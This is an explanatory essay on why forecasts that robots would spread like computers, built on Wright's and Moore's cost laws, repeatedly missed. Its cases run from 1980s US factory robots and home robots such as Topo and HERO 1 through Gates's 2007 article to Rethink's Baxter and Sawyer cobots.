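# Why cost-curve analogies to computing have misforecast physical automation

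## Cost curves and why computing became the model

Physical automation is the use of machines to do work on solid things, such as welding car bodies or moving pallets. Since the 1980s, investors, consultancies and technologists have predicted that robots would spread through this kind of work much as computers spread through offices and homes, with each fall in price opening a larger market. A *computing-style forecast* is a prediction that falling unit cost will make a technology spread as computers did. Many of these forecasts were wrong, some badly, although a few came true and certain kinds of robot did spread fast. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often rest on the same reasoning.

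Cost-curve reasoning goes back to two engineers. Theodore Wright published a study of airplane costs in 1936, and Gordon Moore published a magazine article about computer chips in 1965. Both found a regular pattern in costs, and both wrote with a mass market in mind.

### Wright's law

Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of building each airplane against its place in the production sequence. Cost fell steeply at first and then more slowly, and the curve became a straight line on logarithmic scales. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* traces Wright's interest to the mass production of cars and the dream of a family airplane.

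The dream of a family plane was also a cost-curve forecast. Time's *$700 Plane?* reported that Eugene Vidal, a US air official in the 1930s, had passed on engineers' assurances that volume production could turn out a small two-passenger plane for around $700, with running costs below those of an average car. Architects drew houses with "planeports" in place of garages, and towns built small airports to prepare, as American Heritage recounts. Wright was right that planes get cheaper to build as their maker builds more of them, but the family plane never reached a mass market.

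In its modern form, *Wright's law* is the claim that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. The relation between unit cost and cumulative production is the *experience curve*. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, write it as

c(y) ∝ y^(−α)

where c is unit cost, y is cumulative production and α is a number that sets how fast cost falls. (Their own theory ties α to how many other parts of a design are affected by a change in one.) Doubling y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so the *learning rate*, the percentage by which cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−α). An α of about 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20 percent, which McNerney and colleagues describe as typical. An α of 1 gives 50 percent.

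Take a machine whose first unit costs $10,000:

| Units ever made | Doublings | Cost of the latest unit, 20% learning rate | Cost of the latest unit, 50% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | 2 | $6,400 | $2,500 |
| 8 | 3 | $5,120 | $1,250 |
| 1,024 | 10 | $1,074 | about $10 |
| about 1 million | 20 | $115 | about 1 cent |

Early doublings of cumulative production require few machines. The third takes only four more, while the twentieth takes more than half a million. At a 20 percent learning rate, halving the cost requires a little over three doublings, so cumulative production must reach nearly nine times its current level. A product that sells in the thousands stays in the upper part of the table for a long time.

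Wright's figures are not directly comparable with most later ones, because he measured the average cost of all units so far, while later writers mostly applied the percentage to individual units. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page of cost guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates Wright's measure with a curve on which the first 10 units average $100, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. In Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), which uses individual units, the eighth plane takes 80 percent as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80 percent as much as the fiftieth. Wright's claim also covered only one model of airplane in one plant. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out that people have since read the relation as cause and effect, and have used it to justify public support for whole industries, on the theory that extra production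 will push an industry "down its learning curve". By 1972 the Boston Consulting Group was also building business strategy on it.

The curve may not reflect learning, though it is popularly called a learning curve. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to use that name. Wright credited the savings to more proficient workers, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more planes, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Mishina observes that this list nearly matches Adam Smith's explanation of why a pin factory is more productive than a lone pin maker. Smith was writing about scale, meaning how many pins a factory makes per day, regardless of how many it has made in the past. In most data the rate of output and the cumulative total rise together, so statistics alone can seldom separate their effects.

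Mishina studied Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle. The five planes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. A simple regression gives a learning rate for labour of 27.9 percent, though Mishina warns that the estimate is biased. Boeing had begun converting the plant to a newer bomber in April 1944, and as it cut back B-17 output, labour per airframe rose again, to 21,357 hours in December. Wright's law does not allow for such a rise, because it predicts that cost falls as cumulative production grows. The rebound suggests that the pace of production, or the disruption of winding it down, affects cost independently of experience.

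### Moore's law

Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). His law began as a statement about the cheapest way to make a chip. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain point so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each one. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, estimated that it was doubling every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. He based the projection on a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

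Moore reasoned directly from these costs to markets, predicting that cheap integrated circuits would bring home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications. All of this happened, which makes the article an early computing-style forecast and probably the most successful one.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke down the roughly 65,000-fold rise in complexity since 1959 by cause in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better circuit and device design, which wasted less of the chip's surface. He expected design to contribute at most another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Many who applied the curve to other products did not tie their forecasts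 to causes in this way.

The general form of *Moore's law* drops the chips altogether. It is the claim that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

p_t = p_0 · e^(μt)

where p_0 is the cost at the start, p_t the cost t years later, and μ the yearly rate of change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. They fitted it to 53 technologies and found very different rates. Solar modules have become about 10 percent cheaper each year since 1980. The price of coal, after inflation, has no long-run trend over 150 years, and US nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times dearer since its early days.

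*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains that Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows by a steady percentage, as it does for many products. The difference shows when growth is slow. With a 20 percent learning rate, a product whose cumulative production doubles every two years gets about 11 percent cheaper each year. If the doubling takes ten years, the price falls about 2 percent a year. Extending a price trend over time therefore assumes something about future sales, usually without stating it, which is a problem when the forecast is meant to predict sales.

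### How cheap computing became

The best long record of computing costs is the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 computing devices with a person using pencil and paper. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of that decline came after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. The cost fell by about 31 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, and by about 47 percent a year after 1980. (Nordhaus states these as logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 percent.) At the later rate, computation that costs a dollar today would cost less than a fifth of a cent in ten years.

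The cost of computing was already falling rapidly in the days of vacuum tubes, so chips do not account for all of the decline. But the long run of steep declines that forecasters had in mind depended heavily on an unusual property of transistors. Farmer and Lafond note that a smaller transistor is faster, uses less power and costs less to make per unit of computation. Engineers normally have to trade these advantages against each other. A robot arm that lifts car doors cannot be shrunk to get the same gains, because the doors stay the same size.

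Volume also mattered. Moore wrote in 1965 that chip makers could spread the cost of engineering a complex circuit over several identical items, and the computer industry later did this on an enormous scale. The same processor or memory chip went into machines for banks, schools and homes, so cumulative production kept doubling quickly. Software then adapted the standard machine to each job, so buyers did not have to pay an engineer to redesign it. A payroll program is expensive to write, but copying it costs almost nothing, and every firm with a similar payroll can use it.

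Even in computing, the steep fall in costs slowed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 for central processors, the general-purpose chips in most computers. Averaged over four benchmarks and converted from logarithms to percentages, the cost of computation on these chips fell by about 36 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 percent a year over the next decade, and only 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. One cause was the end, around 2004, of Dennard scaling, which had let engineers double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption. The cost of computation on graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, continued to fall by about 28 percent a year up to 2015 and 17 percent a year after that. So part of the continuing fall came from moving work to a different kind of chip.

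### From falling cost to useful work

A computing-style forecast needs more than a cost curve. It strings together four claims:

1. *Output to cost*: the more units makers have produced, the less each new one costs.
2. *Cost to price*: buyers get the benefit of the lower cost.
3. *Price to sales*: buyers respond by buying many more units.
4. *Sales to work*: the units do useful work for the people who buy them.

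Higher sales add to cumulative output, so the chain can become a loop in which cheaper machines sell more and become cheaper still. Computing followed this loop for decades. But any one of the four links can fail while the others hold, and each failure needs a different remedy. A production subsidy, for example, does not put an idle robot to work. Forecasters therefore have to sort evidence about robots by the link it concerns.

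The output-to-cost link is the most researched, but it is still open to dispute. Lafond and colleagues point out that economies of scale, input prices and research spending also affect costs. Causation can also run the other way. If a product gets cheaper for an unrelated reason and people buy more of it, the data will fit an experience curve even though experience didn't lower the cost.

A cost curve can mispredict price, often because it covers only part of what the buyer pays for. Labour per B-17 airframe fell by as much as 89 percent, while the government's price fell by 40 percent, from $242,200 for the earliest B-17E to $144,824 for the final B-17G. Labour was only part of the cost, and the later planes were also better. Personal computers had a milder version of the same problem. In an example from Nordhaus, an Intel processor cost $218 in late 2005 and the Dell desktop that contained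 it cost $809. The other $591 covered drives, ports, software, assembly and the box, which were getting cheaper more slowly than the processor. Partly for this reason, the official US price index for personal computers fell only about half as fast from 1990 to 2004 as Nordhaus's price of computing power did from 1990 to 2002. For robots, the largest cost that the curve leaves out is *system integration*, the engineering that turns a bare robot into a working installation, including grippers, sensors, programming and safety.

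How much sales respond depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when price falls by one percent. Elasticity also determines whether the loop can sustain itself. Suppose that price follows cost exactly and that nothing else affects demand. At a 20 percent learning rate, price falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. For yearly sales to double in response, and so keep growing at a constant percentage, elasticity has to be about 3. The general threshold is 1/α, so at a 50 percent learning rate an elasticity of 1 is enough. Below the threshold, sales still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year, and fast growth requires something other than falling prices. A modest learning rate therefore sustains the loop only if customers are very price-sensitive, so a forecast needs an estimate of elasticity as well as a cost curve.

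The link between sales and work is easy to overlook because a sale looks like success. Computing has a mixed record here. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow pointed out that computers had spread without a visible gain in productivity, and the same puzzle returned when productivity growth slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power is not what holds productivity back. They argue that firms need to make other investments and reorganise before cheap computation raises their productivity, and they cite evidence that only a minority of firms manage it. Robots can fail at this link more simply, by going into storage after a trial.

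### Kinds of robot and ways to count them

The word *robot* covers several different machines, and a forecast about one may not apply to another. An *industrial robot* is a reprogrammable arm with three or more axes of movement, used in industry. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts these machines worldwide. A *collaborative robot*, or *cobot*, is a robot arm designed to work near people without a safety cage. A *general-purpose robot* is one its makers intend for many different tasks, without re-engineering for each. This is the closest robotics comes to a computer's ability to run any program. A *humanoid robot* is a general-purpose robot with a roughly human body, on legs or wheels.

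*Installations* are the robots that go into service during a year, and the *operational stock* is all the robots in use at the end of that year. Installations are the most directly relevant to the link between price and sales. They can fall in a recession while the stock keeps growing, so a forecast of one can't be used as a forecast of the other. The stock is a closer measure of the work robots do, but it only counts machines, so a robot that welds around the clock counts the same as one that runs for a single shift.

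The *average selling price* is sales revenue divided by units sold, so it changes with the mix of models as well as with cost. Suppose a maker sells ten large robot arms at $50,000 each, and the next year sells the same ten plus ten small arms at $20,000 each. The average selling price drops from $50,000 to $35,000, though no arm has become cheaper. The average also doesn't reflect improvements in quality. If the maker doubles an arm's speed and keeps the price at $50,000, the average stays the same even though the buyer gets a much better deal. A *quality-adjusted price* corrects for improvements in what the product can do. Nordhaus could construct one for computing by rating machines on standard calculations. Robots have no equally natural unit, since one model may lift more weight and the next may be easier for a factory worker to program.

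## Robots forecast on the model of computers, 1980 to 2012

In the early 1980s, American magazines treated a robot revolution in the country's factories as a fact, and some published forecasts were absurdly high. One forecast was that 1.5 million technicians would maintain US robots by 1990. *Newsweek* carried an estimate that 800,000 people would build robots, more than the US motor vehicle industry then employed. In 1989 the US robot industry employed 1,345 people, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*.

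Specialists were more careful. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, wrote partly to correct the magazines. They worked at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research body in Michigan, where carmakers were among the heaviest users of robots. They estimated that US factories had about 7,000 industrial robots at the end of 1982, and they gathered the most respected forecasts for 1990 alongside their own:

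| Forecaster | US robots in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000 to 95,000 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 |
| Expert survey, University of Michigan and Society of Manufacturing Engineers | 150,000 |
| Joseph Engelberger, president of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 |

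A magazine article of 1983, *Industrial Robots*, went as high as 200,000.

Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991) put the count at 37,000 robots. The lowest forecast was about a third too high, and the highest in the table were four times the actual number. The US had 53,000 robots by the time of WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), about 110,000 after the orders of 2000, as Assembly Magazine reported, and about 158,000 according to the magazine's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*. It therefore reached the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range about four years late, the high end ten years late, and Engelberger's figure fifteen years late.

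Robot forecasts went wrong partly because they depended heavily on the assumed growth rate, which nobody could know to within ten points for such a young industry. Hunt and Hunt showed that 6,800 robots would become about 55,000 by 1990 at 30 percent annual growth, and about 100,000 at 40 percent.

### The comparison with computers

Hunt and Hunt also checked the analogy with computers against data, which few people who used it did. The number of digital computers in the US, excluding home microcomputers, grew by about 26 percent a year from 1961 to 1979. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions and are much more like robots, grew by only 15 percent a year from 1965 to 1981. Hunt and Hunt used these figures to warn against wilder predictions for robots, yet their own range required growth of 30 to 40 percent a year, faster than computers had grown.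 If they had applied 25 percent to their starting figure, they would have forecast about 42,000 robots for 1990, which was closer to the actual number than any forecast in the table.

For a few years, then, robots did spread at something like the pace of computers. The two populations also started from nearly the same size, which makes it easy to see where they parted:

| Years from start | Computers in the US (start: 1961) | Robots in the US (start: 1982) |
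|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,600 | about 7,000 |
| 8 | 56,800 | about 37,000 |
| 12 | 133,300 | about 53,000 |
| 18 | 491,400 | about 110,000 |

Over the first eight years, the number of computers grew more than sevenfold and the number of robots about fivefold. A forecaster in 1990 who looked only at growth so far would have found the analogy reasonably accurate. Over the next ten years, the number of computers grew almost ninefold and the number of robots only threefold. The dates for robots are approximate because the reports don't give the exact dates of the trade association's counts.

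Hunt and Hunt had given a reason to expect the adoption of robots and computers to diverge. A firm could put a computer in its accounts department without changing how it made things, and almost any business or government office had a use for one. A robot was part of the production process, so engineers had to redesign some of that process around it. Robots of the time were also what Hunt and Hunt called "dumb machines". Most lacked vision and touch sensing, and a part slightly out of position was enough to make them fail. The proven jobs were welding, painting and moving parts between known places, and once the car plants had robots for these, further growth had to come from harder tasks.

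### The slump in American factories

General Motors' plans show that the forecasts assumed technical progress that had not yet happened. The company had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. The largest group, 5,000, would do assembly, which robots could not yet do consistently in a factory at reasonable cost. GM expected to install about three-quarters of these after 1985, presumably assuming that the problem would be solved by then. Its plans mattered because it accounted for 40 percent of the US robot market, according to Tech Monitor, a technology news service.

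*Robots* (1987), a newsletter from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives trade association figures in which US shipments doubled from 3,060 robots in 1983 to 6,209 in 1985. Shipments were flat in 1986. Users had run into unforeseen problems getting the machines to work on the production line, which reduced the productivity gains they had counted on, and the carmakers cut their purchases. GMFanuc, a joint venture between GM and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, lost $90 million in orders, and its sales fell to $103 million in 1987.

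The forecasts went wrong mainly by assuming that robots, once sold, would do the work expected of them. Sales then suffered too, because a plant manager who can't get the first ten robots running properly has little reason to order a hundred more.

The average selling price of a robot rose from about $63,000 in 1983 to $71,000 in 1986, based on the association's sales figures divided by its shipments. Over those three years the total number of robots installed in US factories grew to well over twice its earlier level, so a learning rate of 20 percent would have implied a price drop of more than a quarter. Inflation and a changing mix of models may hide a fall in the cost of a given robot, but buyers were paying more per robot on average. The robot was also less than half the cost of a typical installation. In one example from Hunt and Hunt's book, a $55,000 robot loading a machine tool came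 with $70,000 of other equipment, engineering and lost production.

The U.S. Commerce Department found that the robot industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989 and never reached the volumes it needed for economies of scale. In 1989 it used 54 percent of its capacity. IndustryWeek's *That Was Then* lists IBM, General Electric, GM, Westinghouse and Bendix among the big companies that left the business. Unimation, the industry's pioneer, had about 1,000 employees when Westinghouse acquired it in 1982 and five a few years later, according to *The Robotmakers*. Engelberger had stuck with hydraulic robots while customers moved to electric ones.

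People in the industry disagreed about whose fault this was. The Chicago Fed thought American designers had tried too hard to imitate human workers and so had built expensive machines that needed frequent maintenance. Many of the designers blamed timid manufacturers. The supply of labour probably mattered as well. The Commerce Department observed that early robots had sold in countries short of workers, such as Japan, Sweden and West Germany, while American factories had plenty of unskilled people who cost less than a robot.

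Japan is the best evidence that the technology itself could spread. In 1982 it already had 64 percent of the roughly 50,000 robots in the non-communist world, according to the USITC, the US government's trade commission. By the time of the Associated Press report it had 176,000. Its robots were often simpler and cheaper, and its government supported both the makers and the buyers. American customers increasingly bought Japanese arms too, and imports reached at least 63 percent of the US market by 1989. GMFanuc, which imported most of its machines, recovered to record sales of $223 million in 1990. The forecasters had overestimated American demand, but foreign competition contributed a good deal to the collapse of American robot makers, so the collapse is weaker evidence of low demand than it might seem.

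### Home robots as the next personal computers

Hunt and Hunt did not expect an extensive home market for robots any time soon, but several start-ups did. The personal computer had gone from a mail-order kit to a major industry in under ten years, and some of the people who had profited from it thought robots would do the same.

In *Personal robots*, an article in the hobbyist magazine *Creative Computing*, McComb (1983) wrote that personal robotics stood where personal computers had been in the early to mid-1970s. Digital watches and pocket calculators had started out very expensive and become cheap as they became popular, and he was sure robots would do the same, until it was impractical not to own one. He expected useful programs within perhaps three to five years, and thought one for home security or vacuuming might do for robots what the word processor WordStar and the spreadsheet VisiCalc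 had done for computers.

The most visible company was Androbot, which Atari founder Nolan Bushnell had set up. Its first product was Topo, a plastic figure on two wheels that cost $495. A brochure reproduced in History of Information's *Nolan Bushnell Introduces the Androbot TOPO* accurately called it "A Mobile Extension of Your Personal Computer". Topo had no computer of its own, and its owner steered it from an Apple II. A more advanced model called B.O.B., for "Brains on Board", would cost $2,995 and use two processors closely related to the one in the IBM PC. It had no arms, but it would be able to find people, follow them around and tell them jokes.

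Androbot projected $25 million in sales for 1984, as Ohno (2018), in *Robotic, But Lovable*, recounts, and folded before B.O.B. reached the market. Ohno also gives sales figures for the company's rivals:

| Robot | Price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Topo I (Androbot) | $495 | 120, of 650 made |
| RB5X (RB Robots) | $1,495 | 800 |
| HERO 1 (Heathkit) | $1,500 as a kit, $2,500 assembled | 14,000 |
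| Gemini (Arctec) | $8,995, later $6,995 | about 60 |

Topo was the cheapest of these robots but did not sell best, which suggests that price was not the main obstacle. The comparison is rough, because many Topos arrived broken and Androbot soon withdrew the model, while the HERO 1 was on sale for about eight years. But Heathkit's own range supports the same conclusion. A simpler HERO without an arm came out in 1984 at $1,000, or $600 as a kit, and sold only 4,000, according to *Heathkit Hero Robots* on the collector's site The Old Robots.

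The HERO 1 couldn't do practical chores, and its arm could lift only a pound. It sold because Heathkit, an established maker of electronics kits, offered it as a way to learn robotics, and a machine that needs step-by-step programming works well for that. Its sales did depend on the work it could do, but the market for that work was limited to hobbyists and some classrooms.

The Gemini was a serious attempt at a household robot. It could map a home, recharge itself, take spoken commands and recite poetry. Arctec had to sell 300 in the first year to break even. When it saw that sales would fall far short, it cut the price by 22 percent, but this wasn't enough. Michael Fowler, one of the engineers, told Ohno that people would ask what the robot could do, hear the list and scoff. They wanted something that washed dishes and clothes and cleaned the windows.

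Buyers of early personal computers hadn't known what to use them for either, so the robot start-ups had some reason to expect that uses would turn up later. But VisiCalc ran on computers that people already owned, whereas no program could have made a Topo wash dishes, because its hardware wasn't capable of it.

### Bill Gates's version

The best-known comparison between robots and computers appeared in *Scientific American* in January 2007. *A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007) likens the robotics industry to the computer industry of the mid-1970s, when Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft. Gates describes both as young, fragmented industries in which a few large firms sell specialised machines to businesses and start-ups make toys and gadgets for hobbyists.

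He then matches the two piece by piece. The robots on car assembly lines correspond to mainframes, the big, expensive computers of the 1970s. Surgical arms, bomb-disposal robots and robot vacuum cleaners are the niche products. Hobbyists who build robots with Lego kits correspond to the members of early computer clubs. DARPA, the US military research agency, sponsored both fields, paying for the forerunner of the internet and later running a desert race for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant broke down after 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course, and in 2005 five vehicles finished.

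Gates admits that robots were far behind their fictional counterparts. It had proved extremely hard to give them abilities that people take for granted, such as finding their way around a room, telling an open door from a window, or grasping objects of different sizes and textures. He expected cheaper components to help. A megahertz of processing power had cost more than $7,000 in 1970 and cost pennies by the time he wrote. The price of laser range finders, which robots use to measure distance, had dropped from about $10,000 to about $2,000 in a few years. He names motors as another costly item, but he quotes prices only for computing and sensing, not for the parts of a robot that push, lift and grip.

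Software is the obstacle that concerns Gates most. Robot builders had no common operating software and could reuse very little code, so they usually started from scratch with each new robot. Personal computers once had the same problem, and Gates says Microsoft BASIC helped solve it. BASIC was a programming language that let people write a program on one make of machine and run it on another, and it was easy enough that many more people began programming.

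Microsoft Robotics Studio was meant to be the equivalent for robots. It included a simulator for testing designs before building them and a library for handling many sensors at once. In a conventional program, the robot reads all its sensors, works out what to do, moves, and starts again. If a sensor detects the top of a staircase while the program is still processing older readings, the robot may fall. The new library handled each sensor's data separately, so an urgent reading could stop the motors immediately. Another component let a home PC do the robot's heavy calculations. Gates pictured cheap wireless machines around the house that would clean floors, fold laundry and dispense medicine, with the desktop computer doing their processing. Bushnell's company had sold Topo on much the same idea.

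The article is more cautious than its title. Gates says that no one can tell "when—or even if" the industry will reach critical mass, or predict which applications will drive it. He thinks few of the new machines will look human and that people probably won't call them robots. The dated figures all come from other organizations. The International Federation of Robotics expected seven million more personal robots by 2008, South Korea's communications ministry hoped for one in every home by 2013, and the Japanese Robot Association forecast a personal robot industry worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025.

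A year later, in Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008), an interviewer asked Gates whether he still expected robotics to take off as the PC had. He said he wouldn't change a thing in the article. He also conceded that robots had no application like word processing that made everybody want one, with robot vacuum cleaners a very small exception, and that really cleaning an apartment had proved tough. He defended his forecast by saying that PCs had also caught on slowly. People weren't sure what to do with them in the 1970s, and watching video on one took about 30 years to become normal.

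### After Gates's article

Microsoft released Robotics Studio, which ran only on Windows, in December 2006. It released the last version in March 2012 and later dropped the product. The common software that Gates had called for came instead from Willow Garage, a California research company whose free Robot Operating System, or ROS, became the usual starting point for robotics researchers. With ROS, a laboratory can adapt another group's navigation or vision code to its own machine.

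Willow Garage also built a robot to run it on. The PR2, which went on sale in 2010 for about $400,000, had two arms, a wheeled base, cameras and range finders. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley taught one to pick towels from a pile and fold them, which was an advance because cloth has no fixed shape that a program can rely on. At first the robot took about 25 minutes per towel. If it had folded at that speed day and night for five years without a breakdown, the hardware alone would have cost nearly $4 a towel. A 90% price cut would have reduced that to about 40 cents, but the robot would still have folded only 58 towels a day.

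The PR2 worked well as a research robot, but it couldn't do household work fast enough to be worth buying for that purpose. Willow Garage therefore made only a few dozen, far too few to bring its cost down an experience curve. The company began to wind down in 2013.

Jibo and Kuri were attempts at a low-priced home robot. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot with a swivelling head, raised millions of dollars through crowdfunding in 2014 and reached buyers in 2017 at about $900. Kuri, a small robot on wheels from a start-up inside the German company Bosch, had an announced price of about $700. Both ventures collapsed in 2018. Jibo cost less than a four-hundredth as much as a PR2, so unit price was hardly the problem. Neither robot had hands, and a smart speaker could answer questions and play music for much less. Low prices did not lead to enough sales, for the reason Fowler had heard from visitors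 to the Gemini thirty years before.

The component prices in Gates's article help explain this split. Cheap processors, cameras and microphones were enough to make a Jibo. Folding laundry also took arms, grippers and a way to control them while handling soft, unpredictable objects, and these had not followed the price of computing.

Several of Gates's predictions held up. Computing and sensors kept getting cheaper, and robot builders got common software, though not from Microsoft. He was also right that useful home robots would be specialised devices that looked nothing like people. But the home PC did not do their processing. Vacuum cleaners carried their own processors, and Jibo depended on its maker's servers. South Korea did not have a robot in every home by 2013.

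His mainframe comparison fitted factories well. RoboticsTomorrow's *North American Robotics Industry Up 20% in 2012* (2012) gives a trade association's estimate of 225,000 robots in US factories, with carmakers still the largest customers. An association official said many observers believed that only about a tenth of the companies that could benefit from robots had installed any, and added that small and medium-sized firms were among those with the most to gain. Small businesses had helped spread the PC, and these firms were the obvious candidates to do the same for robots, but most had yet to buy one.

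Gates hedged with "when—or even if" in the article's first paragraph, so he can't really be wrong about timing. His diagnosis is easier to check. He thought robotics, like computing in 1975, lacked cheap components and a shared software foundation. Ten years after the article, robotics had much more of both, but few homes had a robot other than a vacuum cleaner, lawnmower or toy.

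## Collaborative robots, 2008 to 2026

Collaborative robots were an attempt to sell automation to the small and medium-sized factories that had mostly gone without it. These factories often make small batches, change products frequently and employ no robot engineer. They seemed to need an arm that cost little, worked without a cage and could learn a job from an ordinary worker. The potential market was large. Robohub's *Collaborative robots are broadening their marketplaces* (2016) gives an estimate of 6 million manufacturers worldwide with fewer than 500 employees. Crowe (2018), in *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*, quotes a distributor who had hoped that an early model would be "the iPhone of the industrial automation world".

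Cobots are an unusually good test of the computing analogy. Two companies offered robot arms to the same kind of customer at very different prices, and several forecasters predicted the size of the 2025 market, so anyone can now compare their forecasts with actual sales.

### How a cobot differs from a caged arm

In a conventional industrial arm, a motor turns a joint through a gearbox. These parts are rigid, so the arm can move fast and return repeatedly to the same point. It can also badly hurt anyone in its path. Factories therefore fence it off, and workers go in only after switching off the power.

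EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes several ways a robot can work without a fence. It can stop whenever someone enters its area, or move only while a worker guides it by hand. Sensors can track how far away people are and slow or stop the robot as they approach. The robot can also keep moving beside people, and even bump into them, as long as the force and pressure of contact stay below set limits. The IFR's definition of a cobot includes this ability to limit power and force.

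The limits restrict how fast the robot can move and how much it can carry. A moving arm's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, and in a collision some of that energy goes into the person it hits. An arm and load that are four times as heavy must move at half the speed to have the same energy. Padding and fast brakes help, but EU-OSHA notes that cobots still have less force, payload, reach and speed than traditional robots. In 2016 they could typically lift up to 10 kilograms, according to TRT World's *Global robot market set for massive increase* (2016).

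A cobot's low speed can cancel out its low price. Suppose a caged arm moves a part every six seconds and a cobot every twelve. The factory needs two cobots to match one caged arm. If each cobot costs half as much as the caged arm, the factory saves nothing on arms, though it may still save on fencing and floor space.

How much precision a cobot loses depends on how its designers make it safe. The Danish company Universal Robots kept the rigid joints of a conventional arm and put two sensors in each one. If the sensors detect a bump, the drive system stops the arm within milliseconds. Rethink Robotics, in Boston, put a spring between the gearbox and the joint, an arrangement called a series elastic actuator. The spring softens a collision and gives the robot more time to brake. It also serves as a force sensor, because how far it bends depends on the force on it.

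But a spring also bends under an ordinary load, and a small bend at the joint causes a large error at the hand. On an arm one metre long, one degree of bend at the shoulder moves the hand by about 17 millimetres. A springy arm also tends to wobble when it stops, so the robot must either wait for its hand to settle or work less accurately.

A cobot may still need safeguards because, as the IFR points out, one holding a sharp tool is unsafe around people at any speed. Buyers therefore need a safety assessment, which is one of the costs not included in the price of the arm.

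### Baxter and Sawyer

Rodney Brooks was one of the best-known people in robotics when he co-founded Rethink in 2008. He had run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Rethink had raised $62 million by June 2012, before it had sold a robot, and eventually raised $149.5 million.

Baxter went on sale in 2012 for about $22,000, and its price later rose to about $25,000. It had two arms, a built-in vision system and a screen for a face, with eyes that showed people where the arms were about to go. Users could teach it a new task without a dedicated programmer.

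The springs helped to keep the price down. In *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Paul Maeder, an early investor who sat on the board, describes a plan to replace expensive high-precision motors with cheap ones and use force sensing to work out where the arm was. The springs would also make up for the irregularities of cheaper gearboxes. Relying on software to compensate for the hardware was a bet on the economics of computing, since processing was getting cheaper much faster than precision gears were.

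The bet failed. Maeder says that the extra software cost more than a conventional design would have, and that the company couldn't modify the springy joints without redesigning the robot from scratch. Ilian Bonev, a robotics professor who co-founded a company that makes small precision arms, told Crowe that Rethink had probably spent too much effort trying to fix hardware problems with software.

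Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters in 2015 to load and unload machine tools. The robots could work next to people, but they missed their target positions, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. When orders fell for the part the Baxters handled, the company sold the robots.

In a 2012 talk to engineers, Brooks admitted that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work. He argued that users could teach it new tasks faster and more safely than they could teach any other robot on the market, but said he didn't know whether customers would accept "a different set of metrics". Most did not. Rethink had spent heavily on making Baxter quick to retrain, but its customers rarely used that ability. According to Maeder, manufacturers seldom rearranged their production lines and cared little about how fast they could retrain a robot.

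By September 2015 Rethink had sold about 1,000 robots, many of them to universities. The robots were very good for research and teaching because students could safely work beside them and laboratories could build on each other's programs. The roboticist Stefanie Tellex told Crowe that everyone in robotics research either had a Baxter or had a friend with one. Education was a real but small market for an imprecise robot, as it had been for Heathkit's HERO 1 in the 1980s.

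Sawyer, released in 2015, had one arm, better motion control and a higher payload, but it still had springs in its joints. Cox Container in Alabama used one to pack empty half-gallon containers. The plant manager was happy with its work, although he had to get a local machine shop to make the gripper. He still expected to buy his next robots from Universal Robots, whose arms he found faster and smoother.

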